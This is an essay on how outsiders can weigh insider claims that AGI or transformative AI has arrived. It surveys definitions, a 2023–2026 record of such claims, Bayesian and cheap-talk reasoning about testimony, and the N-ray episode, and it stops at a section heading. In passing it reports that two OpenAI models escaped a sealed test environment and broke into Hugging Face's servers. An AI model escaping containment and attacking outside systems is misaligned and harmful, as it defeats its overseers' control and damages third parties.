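# Judging insider claims that transformative AI has already arrived

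## What do insiders mean when they say transformative AI has arrived?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. For decades it was a distant research goal. Since 2023, people at the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have increasingly said that AGI is close, that they have reached it, or that some larger transformation has already started. Many of them are talking about systems and internal data that nobody outside the company can examine, so everyone else has to decide how much to trust them.

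A surprisingly large part of judging an insider's claim is working out what the speaker claimed. "AGI", "superintelligence", "the singularity" and "transformative AI" mean different things, but speakers switch between them, and the same system can meet the definition of one and fall well short of another.

### The vocabulary

Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, traces the term AGI to a little-noticed 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same phrase in the early 2000s, when he and his collaborators wanted a name for programs that could take on many kinds of problem, unlike the single-task systems then in fashion. That distinction doesn't specify how intelligent the program has to be. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats generality and level of intelligence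 as separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

Later definitions added a level, and they disagree about it:

- OpenAI's charter of 2018 sets the bar at "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- A team led by Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety proposed in 2025 that an AGI must match a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains.
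- Google DeepMind researchers, Legg among them, suggested in March 2026 that it must at least equal the median person in each of ten faculties, including memory, learning and social cognition.

OpenAI has also used a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that neither of the company's wordings works as a measurement. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and whatever a society chooses to reward, and "smarter" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or which tools. Both complaints seem right, though the charter's wording at least refers to something observable, namely who does which work.

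Superintelligence is a higher threshold, usually meaning a theoretical AI that far surpasses humans in all cognitive domains (Washington Times, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a more concrete definition, a system that does a better job as US president, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory than any person could, even with AI's help.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI repeatedly helps to build more capable successors, with people contributing less each time. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* judged in August 2026 that the industry had not fully reached it, because humans still chose the research goals, validated the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

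"The singularity" combines the two. Riemer and Peter (2026) write in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge defined it in 1993 as the point where machine intelligence exceeds ours and begins to improve itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. The futurist Ray Kurzweil later popularised the term and put the merger of humans and computers at around 2045. In Altman's version, from his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", the change is gradual and each new capability soon becomes routine. That version has no visible break by which an outsider could recognise the event.

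Unlike the other terms, transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, which must be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. To establish that it has arrived, one has to look at economic output, employment, medicine and so on, and probably wait, since no test score can show such an effect.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, meets some definitions of AGI but not others. It easily qualifies if AGI requires only generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had argued in 2023 that the weaker language models of that year already counted, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. But GPT-5 scored only 57% on the Hendrycks team's scale, far below a well-educated adult. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* reports that Altman said on a podcast some months after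 the release that "we built AGIs" and that AGI "didn't change the world that much", though it would in the long term. If he was right, AGI had arrived but was not yet transformative.

### Claims and denials, 2023 to 2026

The record begins on 18 September 2023, when an anonymous account called Jimmy Apples posted the rumour that AGI had been "achieved internally". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* called this the sentence of the week. Altman repeated it on Reddit eight days later, hours after OpenAI had unveiled a major ChatGPT update. *ChatGPT boss says he's created human-level AI, then says he's 'just memeing'* (Cuthbertson, 2023) reports that he then edited his comment to say he was "just memeing" and that a real announcement would not come in a Reddit comment.

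The next claim, a sincere one, came in December 2024, days after the full release of OpenAI's o1 model, when Vahid Kazemi of the company's technical staff wrote that "we have already achieved AGI". Kazemi added in the same post that OpenAI did not have a system "better than any human at any task" but did have one "better than most humans at most tasks". Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*, called this a convenient and unconventional definition. Kazemi's claim is certainly generous to o1, but the definition is fairly close to DeepMind's median-human standard. The main difference is that DeepMind's researchers require a system to match the median human in every faculty, so one serious weakness is enough to fail.

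A month later, on 20 January 2025, Altman told followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold and wrote of AGI, "nor have we built it". OpenAI employees had been posting excited hints about new models, which fans took as a sign that the company secretly had AGI. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen reasoned from the staff's near-euphoric mood that OpenAI might have crossed into recursive self-improvement. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, adds that days before Altman's post, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had complained about "vague AI hype" and said that many research problems remained unsolved.

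Within about six weeks, Kazemi said that OpenAI had AGI and Altman said that it did not. Both insiders could see o1, and Altman could presumably see more. They seem to have disagreed about what "AGI" means rather than about the evidence, so better access would not have resolved the disagreement.

The denials did not last. In June 2025 Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Fortune (2025) noted that the line was hotly debated on social media. In February 2026 he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs. techyes' *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi* reproduces both remarks.

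Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made headlines in March 2026 by saying "I think we've achieved AGI." According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman had defined AGI as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, a definition he himself called ridiculous. He asked whether that was five, ten or twenty years away. Huang thought it was possible now, because "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He said an AI agent might build a small app that a few billion people used for fifty cents before it went out of business. He then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero percent. A few days later, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a lower estimate of "70 to 80% there". Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, quotes Brockman's reason, that the models were still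 "jagged", superhuman at many tasks but unable to do some very basic ones.

The largest claims came in July 2026. On a podcast published on the 25th, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Journalists interpreted Altman's remark in two ways, each of which matched one half of Vinge's definition. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, thought he meant that AI can now improve itself, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, thought he meant that AI had surpassed humans.

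The critics also raised different objections. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group objected in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article that the escaped models had not set their own goals and could not sustain themselves, and that OpenAI had been able to shut them down. Riemer and Peter objected that a model's internal parameters stay fixed once training ends, so the one that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it, and that any smarter version needs another training run, which people start. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that designs and trains its successor would also achieve recursive self-improvement, even if its own parameters stay fixed. The open question is how much of that work people still do. Riemer and Peter concede that models already generate training data and write some of the code around themselves.

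In the same month, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, wrote that "superhuman intelligence is here". OpenAI had already announced his departure, which AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026) places later in July, after nearly nine years there. *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), an interview that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published on 4 August, presents the milder thesis that society may have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it, because people got used to abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years before. In September, Brockman closed the launch briefing for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model with "Welcome to the AGI era".

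### Four kinds of claim

These statements fall into four kinds, and evidence that would settle one kind can be irrelevant to another.

Some of these claims express a feeling. Ilya Sutskever, while chief scientist of OpenAI, led colleagues in campfire chants of "Feel the AGI!", according to Fortune (2025). Altman's "spiritual statement" belongs here by his own account, and "we are now, like, in the singularity" probably does too, since no definition came with it. A feeling can be sincere without establishing what the system can do. Outsiders can usefully ask what prompted it. If the answer is a particular result or a particular month of work, they can examine that.

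Other claims, such as Kazemi's and Huang's, come with a stated definition. Readers then need to check both whether the system meets the definition and whether the definition fits the term. As Kahn notes, most researchers reject Huang's definition, because founding one lucky company might not require anything like the full range of human abilities. Huang also named no AI-run company worth a billion dollars. He argued only that one was "not out of the question", so he was presenting a forecast as an achievement. Kazemi's definition is more reasonable, but testing it would require a list of tasks, a sample of people and a scoring rule, and the post offered none of these. DeepMind's framework goes some way towards supplying them, with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education.

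In a formal threshold determination, a laboratory decides whether a new model has reached a level of dangerous capability that its published safety policy defined in advance. OpenAI determined that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity. According to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and planned to limit the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The evidence to ask for is the text of the policy, the tests and their results. The determination covers only cybersecurity, so it would stand even if the model were very poor at social understanding. Its weakness is that OpenAI both set the threshold and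 judged whether the model had reached it.

The last kind of claim is a report of a particular result, which an outsider can sometimes judge as well as anyone. LifeArchitect.ai (2026) reported that on 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, if a certain determinant computed from the derivatives of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can undo the first. One can check a counterexample without trusting Anthropic or Alpöge, by computing the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output.

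Fewer people can check other results. The same newsletter describes an OpenAI system that reanalysed 376 unsolved clinical and genomic records and found leads from which doctors confirmed 18 diagnoses. Only people with access to the patients' records can repeat that check. Hugging Face itself confirmed the break-in it suffered.

Evidence for one kind of claim can mislead when it is used to support another. The break-in was real, and it shows that the models could find and exploit security holes that their makers had missed. But it has almost no bearing on whether AI is improving itself, although the coverage that July understandably mixed the two.

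### What an insider can and cannot see

An insider is someone who works at, leads or recently left an AI laboratory and has seen systems or data that the public has not. Altman, Brockman, Kazemi and Brown qualify. So does Achiam, whose exit Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) confirmed in mid-August, though a former employee's knowledge quickly becomes outdated. Huang is a borderline case because he is a supplier and partner of OpenAI but does not run an AI laboratory. Elon Musk, who also declared "We are in the Singularity" that July, is an insider at his own company, xAI, but largely an outsider to OpenAI's current models. Jimmy Apples was anonymous, and Branwen was inferring the mood of insiders from their posts without having seen what they saw.

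Insiders' most obvious advantage is early access to models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity* summarises OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, which names an unreleased model alongside the public GPT-5.6 Sol. By early August OpenAI had briefed officials in Washington on Astra, which the public first saw on 3 September. So when Altman spoke of the singularity in late July, he was very probably thinking of something his listeners could not try.

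Insiders also have internal records of how staff use AI and how often it succeeds, and months of daily experience with several versions. Brockman described an engineer who could not get one model to handle low-level systems programming, then gave the next version a design document and watched it write the code, profile it and improve it until it was exactly what the engineer wanted. A benchmark table doesn't give outsiders that kind of before-and-after comparison on their own work. However, this is a single anecdote, and Brockman, who chose it, is the company's president.

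An OpenAI employee does not have access to Anthropic's unreleased models or Google's internal data, so their statement about where "AI" stands is partly a guess about competitors. Insiders can also have an incomplete view of their own laboratory. OpenAI, writing about its researchers' use of AI agents, says that the figures fit a broad internal impression of faster progress. It also says that research has many potential bottlenecks and that the overall pace probably won't keep up with the metrics.

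Insiders' largest blind spot concerns transformative AI itself. Its effects, if they come, will show up in hospitals, factories, courts and government offices, which are hard to observe from a laboratory. Companies have to redesign how they work, governments have to build expertise, and workers have to decide when to trust systems that keep changing. Axios argues that even a very rapid takeoff inside the laboratories could take far longer to reach daily life. A hospital administrator or a labour economist may well know more about how long that would take than the person who trained the model.

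## How far should an insider's word move an outsider's estimate?

When an insider claims that a laboratory has crossed some threshold, an outsider usually has little to go on beyond who made the claim and how plausible it already was. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how to combine the two, mostly in debates about miracles.

### Hume's question in numbers

In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume considers how to judge a report that a dead man was restored to life. He asks whether it is more probable that the witness "should either deceive or be deceived" or that the event really happened, and rejects whichever would be the greater miracle. An insider can be honest and still be mistaken, so a listener who has established that the insider is sincere also has to consider how likely they are to be wrong.

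Hume also argued that no testimony could prove a miracle well enough to found a religion on it. The philosopher John Earman, quoted in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, found Hume's principles "either vapid, specious, or at variance with actual scientific practice". Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, calls both the meaning and the merit of the argument highly controversial. Claims about AI don't depend on that dispute, because AGI would violate no law of nature. A closer parallel is Hume's Indian prince, who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned well, even though the reports were true. Water freezes suddenly, with no gradual warning as it cools, so the prince's experience gave him no reason to expect ice. But it didn't contradict the reports either, because he had never seen water in a Russian winter. People who have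 used only the public models are in much the same position towards an unreleased one. They can fairly ask for strong testimony, but their own experience doesn't refute that testimony.

The modern version of Hume's comparison is Bayes' rule. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, give it in its most convenient form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

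To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a laboratory has built a system meeting some stated definition of AGI. An insider then says that it has. If the insider would be 80% likely to say this if it were true and 40% likely if it were false, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds become 2 to 9, and the listener's estimate rises to about 18%.

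Suppose the listener hears nothing from the insider, but an outside group tests the system and it passes. A system that meets the definition would pass with probability 0.7, and one that doesn't would pass with probability 0.05. The ratio is 14, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 14:9, and the estimate rises from 10% to about 61%.

The test is less likely than the insider to recognise a real AGI (0.7 against 0.8), but a yes from it is much stronger evidence because it so rarely gives a false yes. Most of what people cite in an insider's favour, such as intelligence and access, makes the insider more likely to notice a real breakthrough. How often people in that position make such claims when they are false matters more.

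A low prior therefore doesn't prevent us from believing a report if false reports are rarer still. Reppert, writing about miracles, uses the example of a lottery with a million entrants. Any given person's chance of winning is one in a million, yet people rightly believe the newspaper that names the winner. If the paper gets the name wrong one time in a thousand, and the errors fall evenly across the entrants, its chance of wrongly naming any particular person is about one in a billion. False reports of AGI aren't spread evenly over a million equally unexciting alternatives, because "we have AGI" is among the most exciting things anyone at a laboratory could say.

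### Five colleagues and one demonstration

Suppose five colleagues watch the same internal demonstration and all say that AGI is here. If the demonstration was misleading, it probably misled all of them, so their claims are not independent evidence. If they contributed no judgement of their own, their five claims count as one, and a single ratio of 2 turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2 to 9, or 18%. Multiplying all five ratios would wrongly give 32 to 9, or 78%.

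The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers two people, X and Y, who both believe a claim. Their combined likelihood ratio is X's own ratio multiplied by a second ratio, which is the probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is true divided by the probability that Y agrees if it is false. If Y blindly follows X, both probabilities are 1, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's belief adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Even a thousand of them would add no evidence beyond X's own belief.

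Real colleagues are usually somewhere in between. If each of the other four would be 1.2 times as likely to agree when the claim is true, the combined ratio is about 4.1 and the estimate is about 32%. A second witness deserves more weight than that if they reached the belief separately, such as through their own experiment. Goldman would also give more weight to someone who hears the first person's reasons, looks hard for objections the first person never considered, and finds that they fail.

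Several independent witnesses can make even a very improbable event probable. Richard Swinburne, in a review of Earman's book on Hume, describes a calculation by the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. It assumes that a trillion people have died and none has come back to life. Even then, eleven independent witnesses who each tell the truth 99 times out of 100 would be enough to make the next person's resurrection probable. In the odds form, seven would be enough, because each multiplies the odds by 99, and 99 to the seventh power is about 93 trillion.

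Few groups of people at one laboratory form their opinions anywhere near independently. This weakens Gwern Branwen's inference from the euphoric mood at OpenAI, because people who try the same new model and read each other's posts can all be euphoric for the same reason. Agreement between rival laboratories should count for more, though Goldman warns that a common third party very often influences people in the same field.

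### Somebody was going to say it

Listeners hear from insiders who decided to speak, but the calculations so far assume that the listener picked an insider and then found out what that person thought.

Suppose a laboratory has 3,000 staff, and each has a 0.1% chance of posting "we have AGI" when it is false. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody posts a false claim is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one person does is about 95%. If the claim were true, a post would be nearly certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1/0.95, or 1.05, and a listener who started at 10% should move to about 10.5%.

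This applies to Vahid Kazemi's post of December 2024. Kazemi may well have had good reasons, and anyone who examined them would have more to weigh than the fact that an OpenAI employee made the claim. But the post became news because of its content, and journalists don't write about colleagues who posted nothing. Hume noticed the same thing about village gossip. When two young people of equal rank are seen together twice, the whole neighbourhood says they will marry, because people enjoy passing on such news and being first with it.

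A listener learns more from how many insiders make the claim than from the fact that one does. With the figures above, we would expect about three posts if the claim were false, and about thirty if it were true and this led 1% of the staff to post. A listener who can find only three therefore has evidence against the claim. It would be better still to survey all the staff, or to ask a researcher the listener had chosen in advance.

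### Choosing between insiders who disagree

Goldman mainly considers a novice who faces two experts with opposing views and can't judge the subject directly. He suggests five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past record.

Arguments give a novice limited help, because a novice often can't tell whether the premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. But a novice can see when one side keeps answering the other's points and the other side never does, and Goldman treats this as a modest sign of greater expertise. Quick, fluent answers are a much weaker sign, because a well-coached speaker can give them without knowing more, which is a real problem with podcast interviews of chief executives.

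Credentials are good evidence that someone understands how AI models work. They don't show that the person has seen the relevant internal data.

Interests can distort the conclusions of honest people too. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap alone doesn't prove bias, since companies might choose to sponsor research on better drugs. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers competing for money and recognition may all exaggerate their evidence to outsiders, in which case their agreement is weak evidence.

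Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has. Most people today can't assess an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2130, but on the day, anyone in the right place can see whether it was correct. An expert whose predictions repeatedly pass such checks must know something about the subject.

Judging insiders by their track record works well when they make dated, specific predictions, such as that the next model will complete a certain kind of task by a certain month. Announcements of AGI are hard to judge this way because there is no date on which everyone can check whether the speaker was right. Sam Altman's denial in January 2025 and his near-claim in February 2026 can't count for or against his record until people agree on what would have made each one true.

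*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* challenges this whole approach, although it agrees with Goldman that novices have very poor prospects of settling the experts' dispute themselves. This seems too pessimistic for AI, because some results, such as the Jacobian counterexample, are easy to check.

### Cheap talk

Economists have studied a related problem, in which the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something from them. They call messages "cheap talk" when they cost nothing to send and the listener can't verify them. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer, Rayco, which doesn't. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job with high ability and hate it without, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job because it pays better, she will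 claim high ability whether or not she has it, so her claim carries no information.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker who wants to exaggerate somewhat can still convey something true, but only vaguely. Suppose the capability of a laboratory's best system lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and listeners consider every value equally likely. The laboratory always wants them to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the truth, and it dislikes overshooting that target as much as undershooting it. An exact figure can't be credible, because the laboratory would inflate it and listeners would learn to discount it.

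Two vague messages can still be credible, though. "Modest" covers everything from 0 to 0.3, and listeners take it to mean the midpoint, 0.15. "Impressive" covers 0.3 to 1, and they take it to mean 0.65. A laboratory at 0.2 would like people to believe 0.3. Saying "modest" puts their estimate 0.15 below that target, and saying "impressive" puts it 0.35 above, so the laboratory tells the truth. But listeners who hear "impressive" can't tell whether the system is at 0.31 or 0.99. If the laboratory wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even these two messages stop being credible, and listeners should ignore both.

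Phrases like "the AGI era" closely resemble the upper message here. They may be sincere and still cover an enormous range of systems. How much a speaker wants to exaggerate depends on money, rivalry and other factors, but even a fairly small desire to exaggerate is enough to remove all the detail from the claim.

People are somewhat more honest than this theory assumes. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* describes laboratory experiments in which less information got through when the two sides' interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But senders still revealed more of the truth than they would have if they had cared only about their payoffs. So it would be a mistake to treat everything said by an insider with a stake as noise.

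### Costs, admissions and silence

A speaker can gain credibility by doing something that wouldn't be worthwhile if the claim were false. Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) contrasts a job candidate's diplomas and a paid celebrity endorsement with a message that takes almost no effort to leave. OpenAI's slower release of GPT-6 Astra, which the company had rated "critical" in cybersecurity, is more like the diploma than the message. A company that privately thought the model ordinary would have had little reason to delay its own sales. The signal is imperfect because a reputation for building dangerously powerful models can also attract customers and investors.

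Courts rely on a similar idea when they admit a statement against the speaker's own interest. The US *Federal Rules of Evidence* describe a remark so contrary to someone's financial or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true, and New Jersey Courts give the same rationale for their own version of the rule. By this standard, OpenAI's admission that its overall research pace probably won't keep up with its internal metrics deserves more trust than the metrics do.

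However, some statements only look damaging to the speaker. The Third Circuit (1981), a US federal appeals court, repeated a warning that a prisoner who confesses and implicates somebody else may be trying "to curry favor with the authorities". In January 2025, Altman asked people to cut their expectations a hundredfold, which went against the hype but could also have protected the company from a disappointing launch. A warning that one's own product is dangerously capable is ambiguous in the same way.

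If an insider's statement would raise a listener's estimate, the insider's silence should lower it, at least slightly. In the first worked example, the insider would have spoken with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.4 if it were false, so they would have stayed silent with probability 0.2 or 0.6 respectively. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of one third, which lowers the listener's estimate from 10% to about 3.6%. For a typical employee the effect is tiny. If they would speak up with probability 2% when the claim is true and 1% when it is false, their silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.99.

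Young and colleagues studied which silences people find informative by telling 325 British participants about a politician who ignored a question on whether a tax reform had worked. Participants took silence on a favourable question as a sign that the favourable answer was false. They drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member, and when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal. A model based on bias, expertise and pressure to be accurate predicted 98% of the variation in the average answers. The experiment doesn't prove that people reason correctly about silence, but their logic seems sound. By the same logic, a chief executive who avoids a direct question under oath reveals more than a researcher who doesn't post. However, the model leaves out secrecy, and a laboratory may keep quiet about a real breakthrough to stay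 ahead of its rivals.

Silence is the strongest evidence of a bad result when a speaker can withhold a result but can't fake one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of such cases to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. If everyone knows that several laboratories have run a test, the one with the best score will publish it. The rest then look worse as a group, so the best of them publishes too, and so on until silence suggests a bad score. The argument fails if outsiders don't know that the test took place, which must often be true of internal tests.

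### Is it an extraordinary claim?

Many sceptics would answer an announcement of AGI with the astronomer Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The maxim doesn't specify which claims are extraordinary, but it is correct in terms of odds. Evidence makes a claim more likely than not only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against the claim, so a listener who starts at 10% needs a ratio above 9, and one who starts at 1% needs a ratio above 99.

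Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, argues that people misuse the maxim to dismiss anything new. In Deming's reading of Hume, a claim is extraordinary only if a huge number of observations directly contradict it. Ten million falling stones don't count against an aeroplane, because stones have no engines or wings. McMahon, in *Carl Sagan was wrong*, objects to judging claims by common sense, because much of modern science is counter-intuitive.

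This is a serious objection for AI. Models have improved in every recent year, so the claim that a new one can do what the last one couldn't is very ordinary. Someone who demands extraordinary evidence for it is using an outdated prior.

But Deming takes the argument too far. He holds that if even one condition of an experiment has changed, the earlier failures no longer count. By that rule, no claim about a new model could ever be improbable, because nobody has tested that exact model. What people know about similar systems is surely some evidence about the new one.

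A trend can also make it almost certain that an event will happen without making it likely that it already has. Suppose a listener is sure that AGI will arrive within a particular five-year period and thinks every month equally likely. Six months in, the chance that it has arrived is 6 in 60, or 10%, which is the prior from the first example, even though this listener fully accepts the trend. Two years later the chance is 50%, and the same insider's word would raise it to 67%. Trends in capability are even weaker evidence about whether transformative AI has arrived.

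So the prior has to come from somewhere, and reasonable people will get different ones. Someone who thinks mainly of earlier announcements of AGI, several of which the speakers softened or withdrew within days, will start low. Someone who thinks mainly of how often new models have beaten expectations will start high. The definition in use may make a bigger difference than either. With the same invented ratios, three listeners would end up as follows:

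| Starting estimate | After the insider's word (ratio 2) | After the outside test (ratio 14) | After both (ratio 28) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% | 12% | 22% |
| 10% | 18% | 61% | 76% |
| 50% | 67% | 93% | 97% |

The last column assumes that the insider wasn't simply repeating the test result.

After hearing the insider, these listeners still disagree about as much as they did before. Three independent outside tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 14, would raise the most doubtful listener's estimate to about 97% and the other two listeners' estimates above 99%. To match this with testimony alone, a laboratory would need eleven or twelve insiders who had each reached the conclusion separately.

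## How have competent scientists come to report effects that did not exist?

How much an insider's claim should count depends heavily on how often honest experts in that position make such claims when the claims are false. Nobody has a good figure for this, but physicists and chemists have left detailed accounts of some honest mistakes. In two of these cases, a visitor worked out within a day what had gone wrong.

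### Langmuir's lecture

Irving Langmuir, an American chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1932, collected such mistakes as a sideline. On 18 December 1953 he gave a talk about them at General Electric's Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, calling them "pathological science", the science of things that aren't so. He never published the talk. General Electric issued a transcript in 1968, eleven years after his death, and a magazine version, *Pathological Science* (Langmuir and Hall, 1989), brought it to a wider audience.

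Langmuir wasn't describing fraud. In the passage that the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pathological science* quotes, he speaks of cases with "no dishonesty involved", where people fool themselves through wishful thinking or by working at the threshold of what they can detect. He listed six symptoms:

1. The effect stays about the same size however strong its supposed cause is, and even a barely detectable cause can produce all of it.
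2. The effect is so faint that researchers can hardly detect it, or they need a great many measurements to find it at all.
3. The researchers nevertheless claim great accuracy.
4. They explain the effect with fantastic theories that go against experience.
5. They answer criticism with excuses made up on the spot.
6. The ratio of supporters to critics climbs to somewhere near 50%, then slowly falls away to nothing.

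### N-rays

René Blondlot was a well-regarded physicist at the University of Nancy. In the spring of 1903, while studying X-rays, he reported a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after his city. The rays seemed to make a small electric spark slightly brighter. He later used phosphorescent screens, which seemed to glow a little more when the rays fell on them. According to *September 1904*, a short history from the American Physical Society, he and others reported that the rays passed through wood and metal but not water, and that a brick could store them. Blondlot's colleague Augustin Charpentier reported detecting them from rabbits, frogs and the human brain. He thought the human body gave them off even after death, according to MIT Libraries (2011).

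About 120 scientists, most of them French, reported N-rays, and nearly 300 articles had appeared by 1906, including 26 by Blondlot. But Lord Kelvin and William Crookes in Britain and Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer in Germany saw nothing. Rubens tried for two weeks because the Kaiser had asked him for a demonstration. Believers replied that people who saw nothing didn't have sensitive enough eyes.

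The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell* says that some of the physicists who had failed to detect n-rays met at the British Association for the Advancement of Science in 1904 and decided that one of them should visit Blondlot's laboratory. Robert Wood, an American specialist in optics who enjoyed pranks, made the visit. His letter to Nature of 29 September 1904, which Hines reprints in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, describes three hours or more of demonstrations.

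His hosts first asked him to watch the spark change when a hand blocked the rays. He saw no change, and they blamed his eyes. So he suggested they watch the screen and call out when he put his hand in the way. They never got it right, and they reported the screen brightening and dimming while his hand was still.

Next they showed Wood an aluminium prism that supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. They located the bright points by moving a thin line of phosphorescent paint across it, and they claimed to distinguish points less than a tenth of a millimetre apart in a beam about three millimetres wide. When Wood expressed surprise, they told him this was one of the astonishing properties of the rays. In the dark, he quietly removed the prism, and they went on finding the bright points in the same places.

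Wood covers this famous part of the story in only half a sentence of his letter. His next test was better designed. He set the prism with its edge pointing left or right and asked the experimenter and his assistant to tell which, using only the screen. They were wrong all three times and blamed fatigue. Someone who was guessing would fail all three trials one time in eight. If someone who could really see the rays would be right 95% of the time, that person would fail all three only one time in 8,000. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,000 to 1 in favour of guessing, although the test can't have taken more than a few minutes.

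Wood also swapped a steel file, which supposedly made dim objects look clearer, for a piece of wood of the same size and shape. His host, who didn't know about the swap, saw the improvement anyway. Tes' *Historic Blunders* adds that when Wood put the prism back, the assistant thought he was taking it out and saw no rays, although the apparatus was complete. This incident isn't in Wood's letter.

Unconscious bias could also have affected the photographs from Blondlot's side, though photographs look like more objective evidence. Someone made each pair of images by hand, shifting the plate back and forth every five seconds, while the spark varied in brightness by an amount Wood estimated at 25%. The person moving the plate knew which image should come out brighter, and could have held the plate in that position a fraction of a second longer without noticing. Wood proposed that one person swap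 two identical-looking sealed screens, one that should block the rays and one that shouldn't, and keep a record. Another person would take a dozen or more photographs without knowing which screen was in place. He thought this test could settle the question in a day.

Within months almost nobody outside Nancy believed in N-rays. Hines, citing the historian Mary Jo Nye, notes that the French Academy received only one more confirming account. Blondlot reportedly still believed in them in 1926. The Skeptic's Dictionary attributes the episode to the psychology of perception rather than to any lack of intelligence or competence on Blondlot's part.

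Blondlot had earned people's trust. Bauer (2002) points out in *'Pathological Science' is not Scientific Misconduct* that he had won praise for showing that X-rays travel at the speed of light, using the same method he later used for N-rays, judging the brightness of sparks by eye. Goldman considered a good track record perhaps the best evidence a novice can have, and Blondlot's would have counted in favour of N-rays.

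### The Davis-Barnes effect

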